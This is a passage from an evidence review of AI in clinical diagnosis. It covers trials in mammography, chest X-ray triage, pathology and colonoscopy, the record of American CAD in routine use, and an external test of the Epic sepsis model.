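| Breast radiologists with AI | 140 | 4.53% |
| General radiologists without AI | 95 | 6.31% |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 6.89% |
| AI alone | 128 | 6.25% |

This study measured how breast radiologists performed alone, how the AI performed alone, and how they performed together, which are the three quantities needed to test for complementarity. Radiologists using the AI did better than either alone. They found significantly more cancers than radiologists without it, with almost no change in recalls. They also recalled significantly fewer women than the AI alone would have, and found at least as many cancers.

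The general radiologists improved more, finding 25 extra cancers. But they still found slightly fewer than the AI alone, a difference that could be chance, and recalled significantly more women. On these figures, a hospital with only general radiologists would have got better results by following the AI. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), an AI-driven workflow also raised general radiologists' detection rate from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 and their recall rate from 9.06% to 10.4%.

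The contrast fits the formula for team accuracy. Both groups had the same software, so the difference must come from how many of its errors they caught and how many of its correct answers they rejected. Breast radiologists know better which marks to dismiss. Chang and colleagues point out that radiologists could compare each mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI could not do. Some of the AI's false alarms were probably on spots that had not changed for years.

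Two features of the design favour the breast radiologists with AI. They always used AI on a second look, so they might have found some of the 17 extra cancers without AI. Also, if the radiologist dismissed a cancer that the AI had flagged, it usually went unrecorded unless doctors diagnosed it during the follow-up year. This differential verification makes AI alone look somewhat worse than it was.

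#### Putting the breast screening studies together

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled the three studies and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI (confidence interval 17% lower to 55% higher). It advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions. MASAI replaced most double readings with a single AI-supported reading, ScreenTrustCAD counted the AI as one of the readers, and AI-STREAM had AI assist a single reader. An average of the three doesn't describe any workflow a hospital could adopt.

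As of January 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, according to Allegretto. Two large randomised trials, PRISM in the United States and EDITH in the United Kingdom, were under way. PRISM's results will usefully complement MASAI's results from Sweden because one radiologist normally reads each mammogram in the United States. American programmes have no second reader for AI to replace, so it would have to justify its cost by finding more cancers or reducing false alarms.

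### Sorting chest X-rays

AI can also change the order in which radiologists read scans. In the LungIMPACT trial, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether this speeds up the diagnosis of lung cancer (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026).

The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and taken at five English hospital trusts. The software qXR analyzed all of them, and whoever wrote the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to X-rays it classified as abnormal so they could read those first.

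| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment significantly sooner. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, which lengthened the median wait for a scan. When the researchers counted only scans within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

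In the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza blamed delays on the steps after the report, such as contacting the patient and finding a CT appointment. Saving 13 hours on the report makes little difference if the next appointment is a week away. Under national guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 scans in the whole trial happened that quickly.

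An earlier trial by members of the same team shows that faster reporting can help if the steps that follow also change. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That trial included only 49 lung cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two British hospital services also recorded shorter waits after introducing chest X-ray AI, but both reorganised at the same time. One hired another radiologist and someone to guide patients through the process.

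In LungIMPACT, the software's findings were available in both groups, so comparing the groups could not show whether the software made reports more or less accurate. Staff and software disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found nothing that needed action in 21,511.

Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal but that was reported as normal. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was classified as abnormal by the AI and also reported as abnormal. Some may have lost time because a radiologist dismissed a correct warning. But the AI could classify an X-ray as abnormal for any reason, including an enlarged heart, and Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few cases in which the person reporting definitely made an error.

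At a 2024 conference, the team had presented more favorable interim results, which AuntMinnie reported under the headline *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. In the final analysis, the team found no such difference.

### Why breast screening went better than many experiments

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were no more accurate with a good AI than without it. In MASAI, a workflow with AI found more cancers and cut the workload by almost half. Possible explanations for the difference include how the workflow was designed, how narrow the task was, and what the researchers compared the AI-supported results with.

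#### The workflow

MASAI resembles the proposals to divide cases between human and AI, because the AI's score decides how much human attention each mammogram gets. This division clearly explains the saving in work, but probably not most of the extra cancers, since AI-STREAM found 14% more without dividing cases. Hernström and colleagues also describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI. They found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 on ordinary mammograms, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group read without AI, though recalls also rose.

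The benefit of AI may depend on when radiologists see its output. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without it, and replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased cancer detection by only 4%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI gained more because its radiologists had the AI's scores and marks while reading, though they say the different software could also explain the difference.

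Agarwal's radiologists also had the AI's predictions while reading, but did not improve. One difference is that their AI gave a probability for the whole X-ray, while Transpara marked specific places on the image. A radiologist who finishes reading and then turns on the marks can see whether each mark is on a shadow they have already considered or on one they overlooked, which should help them avoid counting the same evidence twice. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving radiologists in a screening programme the same AI with and without the marks.

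LungIMPACT also changed the workflow, but with no measurable benefit to patients. The AI sped up a step that was not causing most of the delay. MASAI measured how many cancers radiologists found, which depends directly on how the mammograms are read.

#### The narrow task

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram looks for one disease and makes one decision. Sánchez concludes that AI has helped clinicians with bounded tasks like this but not with open-ended diagnosis. Software can do some narrow tasks without a specialist. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system detected diabetic eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

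But a narrow task doesn't prevent automation bias. The readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment had the same task as MASAI's radiologists, yet their sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%.

Both results can be true, because the experiment deliberately included many of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI flags 85 of every 100 cancers in a screening programme and misses 15. At the rates in the experiment, readers would find about 11 of those 15 without AI and about six with it. The programme would still find more cancers with AI than without it if the AI helped readers find more than about five extra among the 85 it flagged.

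MASAI may show a small loss of this kind. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the other group. This was the only major cancer type they found less often in the AI group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no sign that AI gives these cancers unusually low scores.

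#### The comparator

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing AI-supported clinicians with different baselines. MASAI compared them with radiologists working without AI. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI also usually outperformed people without it. The disappointing results came from comparing people with AI to the AI alone, which MASAI did not do.

The choice of comparator can't explain everything. Agarwal's radiologists failed to improve even on their own unaided readings, and MASAI used a demanding comparator, since most mammograms in the AI group had one reader and all those in the other group had two. In studies that also tested AI alone, the results depended on who was using the AI. In AI-STREAM, breast radiologists using AI did better than AI alone, but general radiologists using it did not. The Stockholm pairs found more cancers than AI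 alone but recalled many more women.

Of the three explanations, the choice of comparator best reconciles the trials with the experiments, and the workflow best explains the reduction in work. The evidence that the narrowness of the task matters is weaker, because no trial has tested the same AI with the same radiologists on both a narrow task and a broad one.

Lång's team plans to run Transpara on the mammograms from MASAI's double-reading group. This will show how the AI alone would have scored them, and whether radiologists with AI made fewer errors than those without it on examinations with the same score. Two years of follow-up should reveal many of the cancers that the radiologists missed.

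## Pathology, from slide-reading contests to prospective trials

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue, under a microscope or, increasingly, as scanned images on a screen. One of their more tedious tasks is checking whether breast cancer has spread to the sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that fluid from the tumour drains into. Researchers have tested AI on this task in a contest, in a study of pathologists reading slides with AI assistance, and in a working laboratory.

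The size of a tumour deposit affects treatment. A deposit of 2 mm or more is a macrometastasis, and one between 0.2 mm and 2 mm is a micrometastasis. Both usually lead to further treatment. Isolated tumour cells, in clusters no larger than 0.2 mm, usually matter only if the patient had drug treatment before surgery. About two-thirds of patients have none of these.

### A contest with a time limit

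In the CAMELYON16 contest, teams submitted 32 algorithms for finding metastases on scanned slides. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) compared them with 11 Dutch pathologists on 129 slides, 49 of which contained metastases. To simulate routine work, the pathologists were given about two hours for the whole set, or roughly a minute per slide. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.994, and the pathologists averaged 0.810.

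Another pathologist read the same slides with no time limit, took about 30 hours, and reached 0.966. The best algorithm scored 0.184 higher than the hurried pathologists and 0.028 higher than the unhurried one. On these figures, the time limit explains about 85% of the larger gap. The rest could be chance, since the confidence intervals for the algorithm and the unhurried pathologist overlap. The algorithm's score also probably includes some luck, because it was the best of 32 on this test. The top five algorithms averaged 0.960, slightly below the unhurried pathologist.

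The 85% is a rough figure because it depends on one person, who might have beaten the other 11 at any speed. Also, 14 minutes per slide is not a realistic pace for a hospital. The contest shows that the best algorithms could match a very careful pathologist on this task, but it doesn't show how far they would outperform one working normally.

### Reading with the algorithm's help

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, tested whether pathologists could make use of such an algorithm. The researchers, who all worked for Google or its sister company Verily, trained theirs on the contest's slides. It outlined suspicious areas in one of two colours, depending on the algorithm's confidence level. Six pathologists, none of them breast specialists, read 70 slides at what they considered their normal pace, once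 with the outlines and once without, at least four weeks apart.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micrometastases found (19 slides) | 83% | 91% |
| Average time on a slide with a micrometastasis | 117 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Average time on a slide with no tumour (24 slides) | 137 seconds | 111 seconds |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but amounted to only nine more correct readings out of 114. Accuracy on macrometastases and on healthy slides did not change significantly.

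With the outlines, all six pathologists did better than the algorithm alone on both sensitivity and specificity. They complemented a very strong algorithm (AUC 0.99), which did not happen in the chest X-ray experiments. This was probably because the algorithm's false alarms were easy to reject. It outlined something on eight of the 24 tumour-free slides, and the pathologists correctly dismissed the outlines in all 48 readings. A pathologist who sees an outline can zoom in and recognise, say, a patch of dead fat.

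The pathologists also overrode one correct warning. The algorithm outlined part of a hard-to-see macrometastasis with moderate confidence, but all six pathologists called the slide negative, including two who had read it correctly without AI.

The study could not test whether the pathologists would have caught a metastasis that the algorithm missed, because the algorithm outlined something on every slide that had one. The pathologists may have read healthy slides faster because the absence of strong warnings rightly reassured them, or because they searched less carefully and would eventually miss a cancer. When Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists an AI that made substantial errors, some changed correct answers to wrong ones.

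### CONFIDENT-B

The University Medical Center Utrecht later used a commercial algorithm in its everyday diagnoses. Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) report the trial, CONFIDENT-B, in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*. It covered 190 specimens between September 2022 and May 2023, each made up of all the sentinel nodes from one side of a patient's body.

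The main outcome was the use of immunohistochemistry rather than accuracy. This extra stain uses antibodies to make tumour cells stand out, and Dutch guidelines call for it whenever a pathologist finds no metastases on the standard slides. Each stained slide costs about €25 and a specimen at Utrecht averages nine slides, so the work can cost more than the hospital is paid for it. Staining also delays the diagnosis by up to a day. Because these stains find most of what the pathologist has missed, patients should get much the same final diagnosis with or without AI, but AI can change how often the laboratory needs the stains.

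The researchers alternated two-week periods in which pathologists read every specimen with AI and two-week periods in which they read every specimen without it, because switching from case to case was considered impracticable. The five pathologists' work schedule put them in both groups. But the specimens in the two groups were quite different. Tumour cells were present in 25 of the 100 specimens in the AI group and 34 of the 90 in the other, and the AI group had far fewer macrometastases.

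| Specimens in which pathologists needed the extra stain to find tumour cells | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 8 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Micrometastases | 2 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Macrometastases | 0 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| All | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |

The overall difference is tiny (relative risk 0.91, confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65). This comparison is biased against the AI, because pathologists rarely need the stain to find a macrometastasis and 13 of the 17 macrometastases were in the group without AI. After adjusting for size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues got a relative risk of 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88), which they report as the trial's main finding. The adjustment is sensible, and they had identified size as a possible confounder in advance. But a result that appears only after adjustment, in 59 specimens, is much weaker evidence than one from a large randomised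 trial.

The researchers estimate that the AI saved about €3,000 during the trial, out of roughly €36,000 that the stains would otherwise have cost. The saving was small because most of the money goes on specimens with no tumour cells, which get the stain whether or not the pathologist has AI. The estimate also leaves out the price of the software. Companies had informally suggested €1 to €3 per image, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues say the €25 saved on each avoided stain would easily outweigh that. But the software has to analyze every slide and avoids only a few stains. The AI group had about 945 slides, so at those prices the software would have cost between €950 and €2,800, or up to nine-tenths of what it saved.

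Pathologists also spent less time on the standard slides with AI, 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen compared with 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. These figures come from only 27 specimens, which a researcher timed with a stopwatch while sitting beside two of the pathologists.

#### What the trial could not show about missed disease

On the standard slides alone, pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases with AI and 7 of 14 without it. The stains then revealed the others. This protected the patients, but it also means the trial can't show how many metastases a laboratory would miss if it relied on the AI and stopped using the stains.

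Pathologists may read differently when they know that a stain will follow. Their unaided sensitivity for micrometastases varies enormously from study to study:

| Unaided pathologists | Micrometastases found |
|---|---|
| CAMELYON16, about a minute per slide | 38% |
| CONFIDENT-B, routine work with stains to follow | 50% |
| Steiner and colleagues, normal pace in a laboratory | 83% |
| CAMELYON16, one pathologist with no time limit | 89% |

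These studies used different slides, and CONFIDENT-B counted whole specimens. Time alone doesn't seem to explain the range, since Steiner's pathologists took only about half a minute longer per slide than the contest's panel. Steiner and colleagues suggest that pathologists who often use the extra stain may need stronger evidence before they call a metastasis without it. The same algorithm could look far better than pathologists or no better, depending on which row a study used as its baseline.

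Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose dropping the stain when a pathologist with AI finds nothing, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if laboratories keep the current safeguard. In support, they note that the software outlined tumour cells in all 17 macrometastases and 23 of the 24 micrometastases, and that heat damage had made the missed one impossible to see on that slide.

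Twenty-four is a small number to base such a change on, as the researchers acknowledge, and the confidence interval for the software's sensitivity goes down to 79%. The 23 also count any outline as a detection, even a low-confidence one. On slides with false alarms, the software drew about ten false outlines on average, so a pathologist could easily skip a real one. This happened at least once. In one of the two micrometastases that pathologists missed with AI, the software had outlined some of the tumour cells in its two lower-confidence colours.

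The trial also could not measure false positives. If a pathologist saw a metastasis on the standard slides, nobody ordered a stain to confirm it. A false alarm that the pathologist accepted from the AI would therefore have counted as a metastasis found without the stain, which was a success on the trial's main outcome. The researchers think such errors are very rare and cite an earlier study of the same software in which three pathologists each made only one in 102 cases. The AI group also had fewer metastases, which makes widespread overcalling unlikely, but the trial could not rule out occasional false positives.

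### Prostate biopsies

A pathologist reading a prostate biopsy has to find any cancer and grade it, from Grade Group 1 (the least aggressive) to 5. The grade helps determine whether a patient has treatment or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and may never need to treat it.

Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, used hand-stained slides from Indian hospitals to test an algorithm built for laboratories with little automated equipment. The algorithm correctly classified 147 of 150 slides, 109 of which had cancer, as cancerous or cancer-free. The majority verdict of 11 pathologists was right on 146, which is a demanding comparison because a majority vote cancels out many individual errors.

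The algorithm was much worse at grading. It matched the experts' grade on only 57 of the 109 cancers and gave a higher grade on 47. It overgraded all four cancers in Grade Group 1, and put 16 of the 24 in Grade Group 2 into Grade Group 3. The overgrading would do little harm if pathologists reliably corrected it, but if they accepted the grades, some patients might be treated when they could have been monitored. The study can't show whether pathologists would correct the grades because, as Saraf and colleagues say, it had no group of pathologists reading with the AI. They recommend comparing unaided pathologists with two assisted groups, one that sees only where the suspected tumour is and one that also sees the suggested grade.

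A better-known product, Paige Prostate, does have an assisted reader study. According to the review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026), 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies, and their sensitivity rose from 88.7% without the software to 96.6% with it. Saraf and colleagues report that the software alone had a sensitivity of 97.4% in that study, so the pathologists using it did nearly as well. These figures are for detecting cancer, not grading it.

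#### Prospective use

The Utrecht group tested Paige Prostate in a companion trial, CONFIDENT-P, which Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They planned to include about 80 patients and again alternated periods with and without AI. Extra stains take up a lot of pathologists' time here too. In audits described in *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies*, cases that needed them took 33.4 minutes to diagnose, compared with 17.9 for the others. In a doctoral thesis, *Improving prostate cancer detection and grading using novel digital technologies*, Flach (2024) concludes that AI could reduce the use of stains without making diagnoses less accurate, but saved less time than expected.

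A later, larger study, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), describes how three English hospital centres introduced Paige Prostate in stages across 1,613 cases. Pathologists first worked without it. At two centres, they then recorded a diagnosis for each of 386 cases before seeing the AI's output, and certain disagreements went to adjudication. In the last stage, they could look at the output at any time.

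Seeing the AI's output led pathologists to change the diagnosis or grade in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%), and five of those changes could have affected the patient's care. In one case, the grade rose from 2 to 3, and the hospital did not offer active surveillance, which it might otherwise have offered.

The AI deserves only part of the credit for the 19 changes of grade, since just nine ended at the grade it had suggested. In two cases the AI graded the cancer higher than the pathologist had, and the final grade was lower than either. In such cases the AI helped mainly by making people look again, and a second pathologist might have changed some of these grades without any software. The process also required a lot of extra checking, since the study's rules sent 142 of the 386 cases to adjudication.

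When pathologists could use the AI freely, the odds that a case needed extra stains were 50% to 67% lower than before its introduction, depending on the centre. At one centre, the average report arrived 30 hours sooner. Browning and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's maker, say the centres made no other major changes to how they processed or reported biopsies. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out smaller changes in staffing, workload or habits over the two years.

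### Why there is less evidence than in breast screening

MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women and followed them for two years. CONFIDENT-B had 190 specimens, CONFIDENT-P was smaller, and the English study had no simultaneous comparison group. None of these three pathology studies randomised individual patients or followed them to see whether missed disease appeared later. They provide reasonable evidence that AI can reduce the use of extra stains, but very little evidence about whether it changes patient outcomes.

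Part of the reason is that mammograms are already digital, whereas a pathology laboratory has to buy scanners and storage before it can use AI. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that only about half of Dutch laboratories had introduced digital pathology, and none of the pathologists in Steiner's study used it in their routine work.

Routine use of confirmatory stains also makes a trial of accuracy difficult. If the stains reveal most of the metastases that pathologists miss, final diagnoses will differ very little between the groups, and researchers would need a huge number of patients to detect the difference. Counting stains is far easier, but the count depends on local routine, and Utrecht's is unusual. In a survey of 16 Dutch laboratories, 12 said they always ordered the stains before a pathologist had looked at the standard slides. AI could not reduce the number of stains in those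 laboratories unless they first changed the order of these steps.

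## Records from routine use

Trials cover only the hospitals that agree to take part, usually for a year or two. Records from routine care can cover every hospital in a region for much longer, including hospitals that bought AI software and used it badly. But nobody randomly assigned the patients in these records to care with or without AI, so if patients do better where clinicians use AI, the AI may not be the reason.

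American mammography has the longest record of routine use. Most radiologists in the field were using detection software by 2008, well before the systems described so far existed.

### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

The FDA (1998) approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms, ImageChecker, in June 1998. A radiologist read the mammogram as usual, then turned on the program's marks and looked again at those areas. In the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, the program raised the share of cancers that radiologists detected from about 80% to almost 88%. A second look made sense because the FDA estimated that radiologists had overlooked visible signs in about half of the cancers they missed.

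Congress then gave clinics a financial reason to use CAD by passing a law in 2000 that added $15 to what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid for a mammogram with CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

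The first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics appeared nine years after the approval. Joshua Fenton and colleagues analyzed 429,345 mammograms that 222,135 women had between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities started using CAD in that period, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarizes the study.

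| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Mammograms leading to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could easily be, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that radiologists recalled 156 healthy women for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD. A 2011 study described in the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also found more recalls, but no gain in sensitivity.

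Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was more familiar, to address the possible objection that the radiologists discussed above were new to it and mostly reading film. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, covering 323,973 women and 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

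The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it doesn't support the idea that CAD helped and the benefit was hidden because better radiologists worked at the clinics without it.

#### Why the marks did not help

According to NIH, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculated that a 20% increase in detection, the most optimistic estimate for CAD, would lead to one extra cancer diagnosis per 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to pick out that one useful mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist in that position sensibly dismisses nearly every mark, and will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

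CAD may also have done harm when it left an abnormality unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. Taib and colleagues later found the same kind of error when a modern AI missed a cancer.

CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomized trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Yee reports in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* that the two performed about equally well. That could justify using CAD to save a second reader's time, but most American clinics already used only one reader.

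#### Does the old failure still matter?

Today's programs are much better, so the failure of CAD doesn't show that they will fail too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in German screening that raised an alert on only 1.5% of examinations. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on mammograms they had just judged normal, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. That is about one in 11, compared with one in thousands in Lehman's calculation for CAD, so radiologists have good reason to take such alerts seriously.

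Other parts of CAD's history don't depend on how good the software is. Studies before approval found that radiologists detected more cancers with CAD, but in ordinary clinics they did not. Medicare paid for each use whether or not it helped, and CAD was standard practice by the time researchers measured the results. Lehman and colleagues estimated that it cost more than $400 million a year. A much better AI could also spread before anyone knows how radiologists will respond to it at work.

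### German radiologists who could choose

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram. For each one, they could use either their ordinary software or a viewer with the AI product Vara. The AI tagged more than half of all examinations "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. Its "safety net", the source of the alerts described above, showed a suspicious area only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal.

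A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI after adjustment, a difference that could be due to chance, but 16% higher before it. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

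#### How the choice biased the comparison

Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function, and because discussing a suspicious case was easier if everyone had used the same software. But this switching moved healthy women into the AI group.

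Suppose the AI has no effect on radiologists' decisions, and no woman whose examination is tagged "normal" has cancer. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 70% of the examinations with that tag and 50% of the others.

| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal, no cancers | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Not tagged, 12 cancers found per 1,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, all women | 5.0 | 7.5 |
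| Cancers found per 1,000, after weighting | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Without an adjustment, this useless AI would seem to reduce detection by a third.

Eisemann and colleagues learned about the problem from radiologists during the study and changed their analysis plan. Their solution has two steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each examination would be read with AI, given its tag and the particular radiologists who read it. This is called a *propensity score*.
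2. They weighted each examination by the probability of its being in the other group. In the example, a tagged examination has a 70% chance of being read with AI. Each one read with AI therefore gets a weight of 0.3, and each one read without it gets 0.7. The 35,000 and the 15,000 then both count as 10,500, and the false difference disappears.

The weighting also corrects for differences between radiologists, which probably explains the change in the recall rate. The AI group's unadjusted recall rate was higher, even though the group had more "normal" examinations, which should have lowered it. Most likely, the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women.

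Weighting can balance the groups only on what the researchers recorded. A radiologist might have opened an untagged but worrying mammogram in the AI viewer, then switched to the ordinary software for a closer look. That would move cancers into the control group and make the AI look worse than it was. Other unrecorded differences could make it look better than it was.

Adjusting for age, breast density and other factors did not change the result. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI. The placebo should have made no difference, and they found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval runs from about 10% lower to 12% higher, so a moderate bias could remain.

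PRAIM supports the findings of the randomised MASAI trial in a much more varied setting, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. It also leaves the same doubt about overdiagnosis. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The researchers did not yet have data on interval cancers.

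### Colonoscopy in trials and in practice

During a colonoscopy, AI can draw a box on the live video around a possible polyp. In randomised trials, doctors using AI had a substantially higher adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez reports the results of two of these trials, by Wang and colleagues and by Repici and colleagues. The Hospitalist (2025) reports a third, COLO-DETECT, from 12 hospitals in England.

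| Trial | Patients | Adenoma detection rate without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,058 | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| COLO-DETECT | 2,032 | 48.4% | 56.6% |

Results from everyday use have been less consistent, and several studies have found little or no gain. Nabil Mansour, a gastroenterologist at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, told The Hospitalist that the data had been mixed and that randomised trials showed the clearest improvements.

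One explanation is that doctors in trials usually know when they are using the AI, as the colonoscopists in COLO-DETECT did. They may have examined the bowel more carefully when the AI was on, or less carefully when it was off. In everyday use, the extra care may fade. Doctors may even come to rely on the AI to find polyps and spend less time looking behind folds, where the AI can't help because the polyps are out of the camera's view.

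Trials may also attract motivated centres, since doctors who volunteer to test a device are probably more willing to respond to the boxes it draws on the screen than doctors whose hospital has just installed it. COLO-DETECT required doctors to keep the AI on throughout the inspection of the bowel, whereas a hospital's purchase records don't show whether anyone switched it on.

High starting rates could leave less room for improvement, but this can't be the whole explanation, because COLO-DETECT had the highest starting rate of the three trials and still found a gain of about eight percentage points. Still, the adenoma detection rate misses some of the benefit when doctors are already good, because it doesn't change if a doctor finds one adenoma and the AI reveals two more in the same patient. In COLO-DETECT, the average number of adenomas per procedure rose by 29%, from 1.21 to 1.56, while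 the share of patients with at least one rose by only 17%.

The doctors' knowledge that the AI is on and the way they use it seem the most likely of these explanations to matter, because COLO-DETECT found a benefit even in ordinary public hospitals. But none of the three trials tested the explanations against each other. Some of the everyday studies may also have missed a real gain, since changes in staff or patients can affect a comparison of results before and after a purchase.

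The comparison can mislead in the other direction too. If doctors lose some of their unassisted skill after working with AI, as a Polish study suggests, comparing their colonoscopies with and without it will make the AI look more useful than it is.

Even a real increase in detection may matter less than it seems. Much of the gain in the trial by Repici and colleagues came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, which doctors found in 33.7% of patients when they used AI and 26.5% when they didn't. Most adenomas this small never become cancer. Mansour said it would probably take several years to learn whether finding more of them prevents cancers or deaths. The COLO-DETECT researchers, whose trial was funded by the AI's manufacturer, are more hopeful because the AI also helped doctors find sessile serrated lesions. These flat growths are easy to miss and cause a disproportionate share of later cancers.

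### A sepsis warning that was less accurate than reported

In mammography and colonoscopy, the main uncertainty is how clinicians use the software. The Epic sepsis model was itself much less accurate in outside tests than its developer had reported.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, developed a model to predict sepsis from hospital patients' records. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was only 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false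 alarms.

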